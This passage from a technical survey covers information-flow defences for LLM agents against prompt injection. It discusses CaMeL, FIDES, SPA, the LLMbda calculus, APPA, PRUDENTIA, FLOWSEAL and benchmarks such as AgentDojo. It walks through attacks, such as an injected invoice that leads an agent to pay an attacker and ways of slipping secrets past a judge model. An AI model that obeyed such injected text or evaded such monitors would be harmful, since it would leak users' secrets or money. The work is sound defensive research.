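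These policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but *SPA* notes that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security firm SentinelAI, describes the policies as Python functions and warns that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. CaMeL also lacks a soundness proof, and its monitor has known flaws.

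#### SPA and later requests

FIDES, f-secure and CaMeL are mainly designed to protect a single request. *SPA* describes an attack that spans two requests. On Monday a user asks an agent to find an invoice from a firm named Acme and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner then reads the saved invoice, it also reads the malicious instruction, which it did not see on Monday.

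SPA's planner writes one complete plan for each request, in a small language with six kinds of step:

- retrieve a saved result
- call a tool
- query the quarantined model
- show something to the user
- branch on a condition
- repeat steps for each item in a list

Arguments can't contain arithmetic or text templates, so a checker can find every dependency by reading the plan. The checker tracks confidentiality and integrity, including implicit flows, and rejects the whole plan if any tool call breaks that tool's policy. SPA doesn't ask the planner to revise a rejected plan, because an unsafe plan might get through after enough attempts. If the only violation is showing the user a forbidden item, SPA hides that item and runs the rest.

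After a plan runs, SPA saves each result from a tool or the quarantined model in three parts:

- **The value**, which no later planner may read.
- **The label** that the checker computed for it.
- **A description** of its format, why the plan needed it, what it represents and which request produced it.

The planner writes the purpose and meaning into the plan before the tool returns anything, so the attacker's text can't enter them. On Tuesday the planner can tell from this description that it needs Monday's invoice. The plan retrieves the invoice with its original label, and the malicious instruction never reaches the planner.

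The descriptions of installed tools can also contain an attack, so SPA has an optional mode in which the planner doesn't read them. A model first works out from the user's request which tools the task should need, and the planner writes its plan for those imagined tools. SPA then looks for matching installed tools and stops if it can't find them.

The systems can treat Tuesday's payment differently. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the rule for `send_money` checks only whether the planner made the decision in a trusted context, not the labels of the arguments. Under this rule, FIDES would pay the attacker if the planner passed on the account number in a variable. Costa and colleagues' original policy, which requires all arguments to be trusted, would block the payment. SPA would also block it if the payment tool required trusted inputs, because the account number comes from an untrusted invoice.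 But requiring trusted inputs also blocks payment of a genuine Acme invoice, whose account number has the same label, until someone confirms that the number is correct.

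## A proof that covers every agent program in a language

The proofs for FIDES and f-secure each cover one design. If a developer adds a retry loop, or lets the agent run code that a model wrote, someone has to write a new proof. Garby and colleagues instead proved a theorem that holds for every program in the LLMbda calculus, their language for writing agents. The language tracks labels while a program runs.

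### Objections to CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL already resembles such a language, since its planner writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. But its tracking rules have no formal definition beyond its Python code, which is hard to audit. As a result, the two flaws described earlier went unnoticed. The monitor misses assignments in skipped branches, and the retry loop runs outside the monitor.

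Exceptions to the policy can also be hard to find. In CaMeL, an untrusted value becomes trusted when a program inserts it into a string literal, which looks like ordinary text handling. FIDES can deliberately accept untrusted answers that have only a few possible values, but the reasoning for this is in the system's design rather than the agent's program. The architecture of both systems also fixes which model is isolated from which data. A developer who wants to isolate something else, such as a helper that writes and tests code, has to change the system.

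Garby and colleagues also argue that explicit secrecy, the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. An agent that runs a model's response as code turns data into control, and an attacker could use that to leak secrets efficiently.

### A language with conversations

The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which programs consist of functions and calls to them. For example, `\x. x + 1` is a function that adds one to its argument. The LLMbda calculus adds numbers, text, lists and records, and also a current conversation, which is the list of messages the model will receive next. Four operations act on the conversation:

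- `send e` computes the value of `e` and appends it as a message.
- `recv` gets a response from the model, appends it, then parses it and runs the result as a program.
- `fork e` runs `e` and afterwards restores the conversation to its earlier state.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A program usually sends and receives together, which the shorthand `@e` does. With these operations, a quarantined model takes one line of code, apart from error handling:

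```
quarantine = \prompt. fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)
```

The prompt goes into an empty conversation, the model answers, and `fork` then discards that conversation. The planner's own conversation never contains the email that the quarantined model read. Another developer could use the same operations to build a different kind of isolation, and the theorem would still apply.

Labels in the paper's simpler examples are sets of two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. The label `[]` means trusted and public, and the join of two labels is their union. A program attaches a label by writing, for instance, `["U"]:text`. The conversation as a whole also has one label, and the interpreter checks it against the program-counter label (pc):

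| Operation | Condition | Conversation's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `send e` | pc ⊑ conversation's label | The join of the old label and all labels in `e` |
| `recv` | pc ⊑ conversation's label | Unchanged, unless the response's code changes it |
| `fork e` | None of its own | The label from before the fork |
| `clear` | pc ⊑ conversation's label | pc |

Clearing the conversation can lower the label because no earlier messages remain. The new label must still cover pc, because the decision to clear may depend on a secret.

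### Running code that a model wrote

When a program runs a model's response as code, the response determines which commands run next. This is an implicit flow, like a branch with an unlimited number of cases. The response may depend on any message in the conversation, so the interpreter sets pc to the conversation's label while the generated code runs.

Suppose an outsider's email is in the conversation, and the model responds with code that sends mail to the outsider. The conversation has the label `["U"]`, so every value the code computes is untrusted, including constants such as the outsider's address. A tool that requires a trusted recipient will reject the call. If the conversation contains only the user's request, the generated code runs with a trusted pc and can use the tool.

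The theorems hold for any parser that turns responses into programs. The guarantee therefore holds whatever program in the language an attacker gets the model to write. TACIT type-checks the code in advance, whereas this interpreter accepts any program that parses and stops it only if it attempts a forbidden step.

### Policies as library functions

The language has two ways to check a label. The test `l ? e` returns true if the label of `e` may flow to `l`, and `assert l e` stops the program if it may not. Developers can use them to write policies in the tools themselves. In one of the paper's examples, the tool for sending email contains this check:

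```
assert ["S"] (subject + body)
```

The combined text's label may be `[]` or `["S"]`, but it may not contain U. The subject and body must therefore be trusted, although they may be secret.

In this example, a user asked for a meeting reminder to be sent to the sender of the last email, which contained an injected request for a cancellation notice. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent the cancellation. An agent built on CaMeL's pattern sent the correct reminder. It used the email only to get the sender's address, which a quarantined model extracted. The noninterference theorem implies that no change to the email could have altered a subject and body that passed the check. But the tool doesn't check the recipient, so the email could still have changed who received the reminder.

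Label tests can themselves leak information. In the following program, `h` is secret:

```
let v = if h then ["U"]:1 else 1 in
["S"] ? v
```

Because the branch depends on `h`, `v` has the label `["S"]` if `h` is false and `["U","S"]` if `h` is true. The test therefore returns the opposite of `h`. If the interpreter labeled this result with only pc's label, which is public here, anyone could read the secret. The first version of the calculus, from February 2026, labeled results this way, so its theorem held only for programs that used label tests in restricted ways.

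The July 2026 version labels the result pc ⊔ l, where l is the label in the test, so the result in the example is now secret. The rule works for any lattice. If an observer may not read data labelled l, the result is hidden from them. If they may, any value hidden from them has a label that can't flow to l, so the test returns false for every such value and reveals nothing about it.

### A message that depends on a secret

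The paper's example of a blocked message looks like this when adapted to Project X:

```
let _ = @"Remember: the project continues." in
let _ = if ["S"]:cancelled
        then @"Correction: the project ends in May."
        else () in
@"Does the project continue?"
```

The interpreter handles it as follows:

1. The conversation starts empty with the label `[]`. The first message is public and pc is `[]`, so the message goes through and the label stays the same.
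2. The condition is secret, so pc rises to `["S"]` for the branch.
3. If `cancelled` is true, the branch tries to send the correction. The send requires `["S"]` ⊑ `[]`, which is false, so the interpreter stops the program.
4. If `cancelled` is false, the branch does nothing. The final question goes into a public conversation, and the answer is public.

The check in step 3 applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations. Raising the conversation's label there instead would repeat the flaw in Fenton's example.

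A programmer can avoid the stop by raising the label before the branch. The program could fork the conversation and send a message marked secret before testing `cancelled`. The forked conversation would already have the label `["S"]`, so the correction could go through. Afterwards, `fork` would restore the public conversation, and any result from the fork would be secret.

### Noninterference for runs that may not finish

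A program that calls a model can end in many ways, each with some probability. These probabilities may sum to less than one, because some runs loop forever and the interpreter stops others. Requiring the probabilities to match exactly would therefore exclude many programs that leak information only by failing to finish, so the theorem needs a definition that allows this leak and no other.

Garby and colleagues tried comparing only the runs that finish and found that this was incorrect. For example, suppose a program asks the model, in a public conversation, to choose the morning or the afternoon for a meeting, and the model picks each half the time. If the answer is "morning", the program enters a branch that tries to send a message only when `cancelled` is true. The interpreter stops it there, as in the previous example. Otherwise, the program returns the model's answer.

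| Secret | "Morning" | "Afternoon" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cancelled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among the runs that finish, "afternoon" has probability one half in the first case and one in the second, so the program violates the obvious definition. But for any given answer from the model, all runs that finish return the same result, whatever the secret is, so the program leaks only through the stop. Termination-insensitive noninterference is supposed to allow that leak, and a definition that rules it out would also rule out the interpreter's method of blocking leaks.

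The definition that works asks whether the two sets of probabilities could become equal if more runs finished. Here they could, because the missing 0.5 in the second row might all have been "morning". In general, let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the two programs finish with an outcome that looks like q to an observer with label m. They are compatible if some ω satisfies

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

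Write C₀ ~ₘ C₁ if two starting conversations look the same to this observer, and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ if two programs, including their data, do. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, TIPNI(m), is then the condition:

if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible.

The main theorem is that TIPNI(m) holds for every observer m in programs without deliberate exceptions. If every run finishes, both totals are one, so compatible probabilities must be equal and the condition becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference. If the model is deterministic, the condition becomes the usual termination-insensitive noninterference.

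#### How much can leak

The definition also limits the leak numerically. Let d₀ and d₁ be the probabilities that the two programs fail to finish. Then

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2.

If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the difference is at most 0.15. The calculation uses the fact that |a − b| = 2 max(a, b) − a − b. Compatibility means that the larger of the two probabilities, summed over all outcomes, comes to at most one. The probabilities themselves add up to 0.9 and 0.8, so

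½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ ½ (2 − 0.9 − 0.8) = 0.15.

This measure is half the total difference in outcome probabilities, so the probability of a single outcome can differ by more than the measure. For example, the program might answer "yes" and "no" with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 for one secret, and 0.3 and 0.5 for the other. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the measure is 0.15. An observer who starts with even odds, and guesses at random when no result appears, would identify the secret correctly 57.5% of the time. An observer who also treats a missing result as evidence would be right 60% of the time.

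The bound is useful only if most runs finish. If the program fails half the time for each secret, the limit rises to 0.5.

#### The proof

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues construct a suitable ω for any program. They define a second way to run a program, which skips a computation as soon as its label becomes hidden from the observer and puts an empty value in its place. In the meeting program, this skips the branch on `cancelled`, so every run finishes, and "morning" and "afternoon" each have probability 0.5.

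Let ω₀ and ω₁ be the probabilities from running the two programs this way. The proof needs three facts:

1. Skipping never makes an outcome less likely, so μ₀ ≤ ω₀ and μ₁ ≤ ω₁.
2. The skipping version doesn't use hidden data, so ω₀ = ω₁ whenever the starting states look alike.
3. The probabilities in ω₀ add up to at most one.

Together they give μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁, so both programs have the same upper bound, as the definition requires. Programs in this language can write and run new code, so the proof can't delete the secret parts from a program's text in advance. It has to describe how those parts are skipped as the program runs, which took 76 rules.

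### Accepting untrusted data without releasing secrets

The email tool rejects any subject that comes from an outsider's message. But a user might reasonably want the assistant to classify a message as "meeting", "invoice" or "general" and use the category as the subject of its reply. The operation `endorse` permits this by changing the label on the text to trusted. If `category` is the quarantined model's answer, `endorse [] category` returns the same text with a trusted label.

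Its rule treats the two parts of a label separately. The result takes its integrity from the requested label and its confidentiality from the original value, and then joins both with pc. This has two consequences:

- A program can't use `endorse` to publish a secret. `endorse [] (["S"]:"password")` still has the label `["S"]`.
- `endorse` has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted pc, because the result is still untrusted. An attacker who gets such code to run can't use it to make their own data trusted.

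Noninterference for integrity can't be guaranteed in programs that use `endorse`, since the operation exists to make exceptions to it. Garby and colleagues instead prove noninterference for confidentiality, which holds even if the program uses `endorse`. Their insulated theorem establishes TIPNI(m) for every observer m whose view depends only on the confidentiality part of labels. The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker writes or which values the program endorses.

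A careless endorsement could therefore let an outsider choose which account the company pays, though it couldn't make a confidential thread public. The payment might be the worse outcome for the company, but every such exception appears in the program as `endorse`, so an auditor knows where to look for the mistake.

The theorem requires only that labels divide into two independent parts, and the exceptions can affect either one. Swapping the roles of the two parts gives a declassification operation that can release secrets but leaves integrity intact.

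### What Lean has checked

The researchers wrote the language's rules in Lean, which checked both noninterference theorems, the numerical bound and the lemmas behind them. The proofs rely on three general axioms of Lean and add none about agents or models.

Lean also checked the interpreter. Only `recv` involves chance, so the interpreter takes as an extra input a table with one response for each call and each possible conversation. Once the table is fixed, the run is deterministic. In a real run, the interpreter gets each response by querying the model when it needs one.

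The correctness theorem connects this interpreter to the probabilities in the noninterference theorem. If every answer in the book is drawn at random from the model's distribution, each outcome has the same probability as under the language's rules. For example, a program might ask a model twice, in separate forks, for a coin flip that lands heads with probability 0.3, and return the number of heads. The rules and a random book both give probabilities of 0.49 for no heads, 0.42 for one and 0.09 for two. The theorem treats each answer as a fresh random draw that depends only on the conversation.

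Proofs about security software often cover a simplified version of the system, as with the SAFE processor, and the product may behave differently. Here the theorem covers the same interpreter that ran the paper's examples and called the model, so no one had to translate it into another language afterwards. An early Python prototype of about 4,000 lines guided the design, but the researchers no longer use it. The proof doesn't cover Lean's compiler or the code that makes the web request, which Lean treats as an unknown function.

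### Stopped runs and retries

Because a stopped run can reveal something about a secret, a retry loop outside the language would recreate CaMeL's problem. If the loop is inside the language, the usual rules apply to it, so an error that depends on untrusted data makes the next attempt untrusted too. The agent might then be unable to use any tool that requires trust.

The researchers' test agent, RANDORI, avoids this by doing trial runs first. The planning model writes a program, and the agent runs it on made-up data with imitation tools. Reading a file returns a fixed placeholder, and sending money does nothing. The agent can safely return error messages to the model because they contain nothing from the real account. After the trial runs, the model writes a final version, still without having read any real data, and the agent runs it once.

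However, the imitation tools used in practice runs don't raise information-flow errors, so a program that breaks a policy can pass every practice run and then stop during the real task.

### What the theorem can't express

TIPNI compares only the final conversation and the final value, and it ignores how long a run takes. The calculus also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, and it represents tools as functions that change a simulated state. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include interaction with external tools. A real assistant sends messages while it runs, and an outsider keeps those messages even if the interpreter later stops the program. Askarov and colleagues showed that a program with such output can leak far more than one bit through termination.

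Nor can the theorem express who decided that an endorsement should happen. In these two programs, `a` and `b` are untrusted:

```
if endorse [] a then endorse [] b else {}
endorse [] (if a then b else {})
```

Both programs compute the same value with the same label, so a definition based on final results can't distinguish them. But in the first program, the attacker's value `a` determines whether the second endorsement happens, while the second program always performs exactly one endorsement.

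The difference matters when one endorsement leads to another. Suppose the assistant endorses a sentence from an email and then includes it in the planner's conversation. The conversation still counts as trusted, so the code that the planner writes next can endorse further data, perhaps following an instruction in that sentence.

As a partial fix, the paper offers a library function that adds a third mark, E, to every value it endorses and stops the program if the value already has that mark. The parser must also reject generated code that uses plain `endorse`. These changes affect only the set of labels, the parser and the library, so the existing theorems still hold. The researchers don't yet have a formal statement of what the extra mark guarantees.

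## Deliberate release of secrets and acceptance of untrusted data

The mail assistant needs a declassification to send a partner firm a report based on confidential mail, and an endorsement to copy a meeting date from an outsider's message into the calendar. Each exception weakens the guarantee, and an attacker may be able to use the exception to do more than the user intended to allow.

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of a program that sells information. The program must keep the information secret until the customer pays and then release it. A useful proof has to show that the customer can't get the information without paying, or get some other secret along with it. The paper sorts the many existing definitions of safe release by what the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

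### Four questions about a release

Suppose the user wants the assistant to tell a partner firm the delivery date for Project X, which appears in a confidential thread. A policy could answer the four questions like this:

| Question | Rule | What can go wrong without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The delivery date and nothing else from the thread | The report includes the budget |
| Who? | The user controls the release | The partner's own email determines which facts the report contains |
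| Where? | Only the function that writes progress reports may release the date | The assistant puts the date in a public web search |
| When? | After both firms have signed the contract | The partner learns the date while still negotiating |

A policy that controls one aspect of a release well can still fail on another. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that allows at most four digits of a card number into a shop's log. An attacker who can choose which digits are logged could pick different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number. A rule that lets the assistant reveal one date per message has the same weakness, because the partner could ask about a different milestone each week.

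Sabelfeld and Myers gave a precise "what" rule, called delimited release. The programmer marks the expressions that the program may release, and the definition adds a condition to noninterference:

if s₁ =ʟ s₂, and every marked expression has the same value in s₁ and s₂, then the observer sees the same result from both.

If the delivery date is the only marked expression, two mailboxes with the same date and different budgets must produce the same report. But the definition ignores how hard a calculation is, so it can accept this program:

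```
out := declassify(hash(password))
out := password
```

A hash function turns a text into a code that is hard to reverse. If no two passwords share a code, any two states that agree on the code also agree on the password. The definition then treats the password as already released, although in practice nobody could work it out from the code.

"Where" rules limit releases to particular lines of code, but which line runs can also reveal a secret. Suppose the user has approved two reports, and the assistant sends the first if the secret `cancelled` is true and the second otherwise. The recipient learns the value of `cancelled` from which report arrives. According to Sabelfeld and Sands, one published definition accepts such programs, while another requires the programmer to declassify the test as well.

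The same questions help with endorsement. For the calendar entry, the user might accept only the date from the outsider's message, and only as an argument to the calendar tool, while the rest of the message stays untrusted.

### Releases that an attacker can't steer

Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification, which answers the "who" question. It compares a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who also supplies some of the data or code. A system is robust if active attackers learn nothing that they couldn't have learned by watching. Write P(a, s) for what the attacker sees when they supply a and the starting state is s. For any two inputs a and a′, and any two states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in secrets, the condition is:

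if P(a, s₁) = P(a, s₂), then P(a′, s₁) = P(a′, s₂).

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize the Project X mail and send the summary to the partner firm, which has also written to the user. Two possible mailboxes differ only in the project's budget, which is 40,000 in one and 60,000 in the other. If the partner's message is ordinary, both summaries mention only the delivery date and are identical. If the message contains a hidden instruction to include the budget and the model follows it, the summaries differ, so the assistant is not robust.

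An assistant that always sent the budget to the partner would pass this test, because the partner's message would not affect what it sent. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that robust declassification treats any leak as intended unless an attacker can affect it. Robust declassification therefore needs a separate rule about what the system may release.

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES's trusted-action policy, used without the confidentiality check, as a form of robust declassification. A message can then go to someone outside its list of readers only if the planner decided in a trusted context to send it. This holds only if the policy also requires every argument to the tool call to be trusted. Under the looser email rule from their tests, the partner can't cause an email to be sent or change its recipient, but can still influence which secrets the quarantined model puts in the summary.

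Full robustness would also block some ordinary requests. If the partner asks about the second milestone, the partner's message determines which date the assistant reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore defined qualified robustness, in which a program may endorse the attacker's choice. The definition treats the endorsed value as if it could have been anything, and ignores what the attacker gains by choosing it. According to Sabelfeld and Sands, the drawback is that an exception can now hide an unrelated leak. The LLMbda calculus is stricter here, since its `endorse` operation can't make secret data public.

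### Measuring a release in bits

A policy can also limit how much information a program releases. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training record, while quantitative information flow limits how much a program's output reveals about a secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) bases its measure on the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try.

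Let H be the secret and L the output. Before the attacker sees the output, the best guess is the most likely secret, which is right with probability

V(H) = max over h of P[H = h].

Afterwards, the attacker can make the best guess for each output. The average chance of success is

V(H|L) = Σ over l of (max over h of P[L = l | H = h] × P[H = h]).

The min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(H|L) / V(H)), so each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. For example, testing one guess at a random six-digit PIN raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million, a leakage of 1 bit.

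Each term in the formula's sum is at most V(H), because a conditional probability is at most one. If there are n possible outputs, V(H|L) is therefore at most n × V(H), and the leakage is at most log₂ n. Smith proves that the leakage equals log₂ n if the program is deterministic, all secrets are equally likely and every output is possible. The upper limit holds even if the program is not deterministic and its workings are unknown, so it also applies to a language model when ordinary code restricts its answers to a fixed list.

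| Answers the attacker receives | Possible outcomes | Maximum leakage |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One yes, no or error message | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One choice among eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Results of forty guesses at a password | 41 | 5.4 bits |
| Forty unrestricted yes/no answers | about 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |

The last two rows both involve forty answers. A wrong guess at a password rules out only that password, so forty guesses have 41 possible outcomes: a match on one of them, or no match. But an answer to whether the secret is above some number can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty such answers are enough to find the exact value of a salary below a million. Smith notes that a single question of either kind leaks 1 bit, which makes it hard to predict the leakage of a sequence from its parts. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and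 Adaptive Adversaries* gives a method for computing an attacker's best strategy when each question can depend on earlier answers.

Researchers had mostly used Shannon's mutual information, which GIF also uses. Smith objected that it can make a dangerous program look safe. For example, two programs might each handle a random 32-bit key. The first prints the whole key if the last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. By mutual information, the first leaks about 4.2 bits and the second leaks 5. Yet an attacker who sees the output can guess the key correctly about one time in eight with the first program and one time in 134 million with the second. Min-entropy leakage is about 29 bits for the first and 5 for the second.

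Some threats don't fit the model of an attacker who makes one guess at the whole secret. In *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, Chatzikokolakis (2013) presents a generalisation of this model, developed with Alvim, Palamidessi and Smith, in which the analyst specifies how much each guess is worth to the attacker.

### Small answers from a quarantined model

The limit on leakage suggests an exception for agents in which the planner could freely use a quarantined model's answer if it has only a few possible values. A yes or no cannot contain an injected instruction. To support this, Costa and colleagues add a type to each label in FIDES. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no value to a choice from a list to free text. A policy may allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer to affect a consequential action because the untrusted data contributes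 at most 1 bit.

This exception seems reasonable for the meeting request, because the user can delete an unwanted calendar entry caused by an attacker. Suppose instead that the user tells the assistant to pay an invoice for 50,000 if the supplier's mail confirms that the goods have arrived. An attacker who can make the quarantined model answer "yes" can then cause the payment with 1 bit.

Small answers can also breach confidentiality. The secret `cancelled` is a single bit, so one truthful answer can reveal all of it. Restricting the number of possible answers limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but not how harmful each outcome can be. A policy therefore has to consider the worst action that an answer can trigger, and it should probably not allow the exception at all for payments.

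The exception also becomes weaker with repeated use. The join of two yes-or-no types is still a yes-or-no type, so the labels Costa and colleagues describe don't show that forty answers can together carry 40 bits, more than the 33 or so needed to specify a ten-digit account number. In most tasks the attacker would have much less influence, because they don't choose the planner's questions. But a guarantee based on capacity would need a running total of bits, like the one the Fuzz language keeps for privacy losses.

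In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that uses small answers without this automatic exception. An agent can start a temporary branch to read untrusted data. Before starting it, the agent fixes the form of the answer, which may contain items such as yes-or-no values, bounded numbers or choices from a list, but no free text. For example, a support agent's branch could read a public web page and return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that a compromised branch can still return a false answer in the correct form. The answer therefore stays untrusted, and as confidential as before, unless the administrators have explicitly decided otherwise.

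### Asking the user

In PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' version of FIDES, a user can endorse data once or approve individual tool calls. Their example is a harmless email, labelled untrusted, containing a to-do list of ten items that each require a trusted action. If the user endorses the email, the planner can read it without making its context untrusted and then complete all ten tasks. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls.

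The agent decides when to ask the user for an endorsement. If the task is only to answer a question about the email, no consequential action will follow, so asking would waste the user's time. The agent can instead read the email without an endorsement and let its context become untrusted. PRUDENTIA then also reveals all other hidden data, because hiding it would no longer save any approvals.

Endorsing an email is a harder decision than approving a call, even though it takes fewer clicks. A user approving a payment can check the amount and the account, but a user endorsing an email has to predict what a model will do after reading it. If the email lists ten ordinary tasks and hides an eleventh in invisible type, the user may endorse it after seeing only ten, and the planner could then carry out all eleven. Separate approvals would show the extra action, but only help if the user is still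 paying attention, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests cause fatigue. An endorsement request should at least display the exact text the model will receive.

Kolluri and colleagues considered a matching option to declassify data once but left it out, because whether private data may be shared depends heavily on the situation. PRUDENTIA instead prompts the user about each call that would release private data. With the mail assistant, the user decides whether a particular summary may go to a particular recipient, rather than making a thread public for the rest of the task.

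### Recovery after a blocked call

When a policy check fails, many agents can only give up or try something else. APPA looks for permitted ways to continue. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can't help if a call fails because of its labels, since new data can only make the labels more restrictive. The agent needs one or more of these steps, which the administrators must have set up in advance:

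- **An earlier action.** A refund might require the manager's approval to be on record first.
- **A ruling.** An authority permits one specific call.
- **A transformation.** Trusted code removes confidential details, for example, and gives the result a less restrictive label.
- **A separate branch.** A temporary copy of the conversation handles data that would restrict the main one.

APPA searches the possible combinations and reports those that would unblock the call. Suppose only the user may read the summary, so the assistant can't send it to the manager. If the policy gives the user authority over mail to the manager, the assistant can ask the user for a ruling. The ruling applies only to this text and this recipient, and only once. It leaves the labels unchanged, so the assistant needs another ruling if it rewrites the summary.

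The authority can be a set of rules, a person or a language model. Administrators give it a mandate, which limits the recipients and trust levels it may accept. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even an attacker who controls everything the agent's model reads can't cause a forbidden release unless the mandates cover every requirement the release fails. They describe this as authorised and audited release, and don't claim noninterference. An authority can make mistakes within its mandate, so a broad mandate gives little protection.

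APPA also handles tools that read and send data in one call. In one of its tests, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. APPA adds the label that the ledger's data will have and blocks the call before the tool reads anything. A monitor that checks only the labels from before the call would find nothing confidential and allow the call. APPA's check works only if the tool's description declares the data's label correctly.

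Policies about when an action is allowed rely on a log of completed actions. A policy can require an earlier approval, for instance, or forbid paying the same invoice twice. But if a payment succeeds and its confirmation gets lost, the log won't include the payment, and the policy could allow the assistant to pay again. Kravchenko and colleagues advise developers to compare the log with the real outcomes, or to make the payment tool reject duplicates.

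### A second model as judge

People are slow to review each release, and written rules can't easily tell whether a paragraph reveals a secret. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to decide what can be released. Their system, FLOWSEAL, protects a user's private records from outsiders who try to persuade the agent to disclose them. Its three security levels, from highest to lowest, are protected records, the agent's working context once the agent has read a record, and outside recipients.

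Ordinary code intercepts everything the agent tries to send or share. It always allows trusted recipients and always blocks recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, content c may go to destination d only if

label(c) ⊑ label(d), or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

Here `declassify` is a call to the second model, which receives the relevant protected records and the proposed message and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. It should return SAFE only if the message contains nothing derived from the records.

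Shim and colleagues prove that no information from a protected record reaches an outside recipient unless the second model wrongly outputs SAFE. The proof is short because every outgoing message has to pass the check. But a learned component still has to decide whether a message reveals a secret, which is the difficult part, and an attacker can influence the wording of the message it reads.

Shim and colleagues reply that the second model has an easier job than the agent. It makes a single yes-or-no judgement without reading the attacker's conversation, and it can compare the message with the actual records to recognise a paraphrase. The intercepting code calls it even if the agent doesn't realise that privacy is at stake. In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack. For one attack, they also tried removing or replacing parts of the system:

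| Configuration | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Second model replaced by "always BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Second model replaced by "always SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception | 28.4% | 81.2% |

With "always SAFE", the system leaked almost as much as without interception. With "always BLOCKED", it completed no tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data's owners ignored requests for permission. The second model therefore provided nearly all the useful protection in this experiment. The difference between 0.5% and 1.3% is probably noise, since the stricter setting should not leak more.

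These results are encouraging for ordinary conversations, but they are weak evidence about the attack on the mail assistant, because Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model. They report that the second model mostly fails on paraphrases, and they suggest that an attacker might split a fact among several messages that each look harmless. An attacker can also try repeatedly. One attack obtained at least one sensitive item in 2.4% of runs, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would succeed at least once about 91% of the time.

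FLOWSEAL also often failed to release information that the owner was willing to share. When outsiders made legitimate requests, it disclosed only 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61.0–85.6% for four defences based on prompts or filters. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. Their definitions move a recipient to the trusted group once the owner consents, and members of that group may always receive messages. But the definitions also limit the new permission to the authorised records, so it isn't clear how far one consent extends. APPA's single-use rulings avoid this uncertainty, and its mandates could limit the damage from a wrong SAFE. For example, an administrator could let the second model approve progress reports to the partner firm but require a person's approval for mail to anyone else.

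## Measured effects on attacks, completed tasks and human approvals

An agent that refused every tool call would satisfy all the security theorems described so far. Researchers therefore run agents on benchmarks to find out how many tasks the agents still complete, how often a person has to step in, and which attacks succeed.

### AgentDojo and WASP

Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, Slack team, travel site and bank. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

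An attack combines a user task with an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The benchmark's code inserts an instruction to carry out that goal into data the agent will read. Costa and colleagues and *SPA* both used the Tool Knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows the available tools and names the calls the agent should make. *SPA* ran 949 combinations of task and goal. After each run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

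WASP (2025) tests web-browsing agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Kolluri and colleagues describe 21 attacker goals and only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. The attack text is in a forum post or an issue report, and either states the goal directly or tells the agent to click a link that contains it. Combining the goals, tasks and two forms of attack text gives 84 test cases. Kolluri and colleagues count an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the agent never achieves the attacker's goal, so their attack rates are not comparable with AgentDojo's.

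### Counting approvals

Studies of protected agents usually block every call that fails a policy check and compare the share of tasks the agent completes with that of an unprotected agent that may do anything. Kolluri and colleagues object that this comparison is uneven, because real products don't let unprotected agents act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only calls without approval but asks the user to approve the others. The usual comparison thus assumes that a user approves everything the unprotected agent does, without counting those approvals, while allowing the protected agent none.

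They propose two measures that count approvals for both. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need a person's approval. For a protected agent, these are the calls that fail the policy check. For an unprotected agent, they are all consequential calls. With n tasks,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n,

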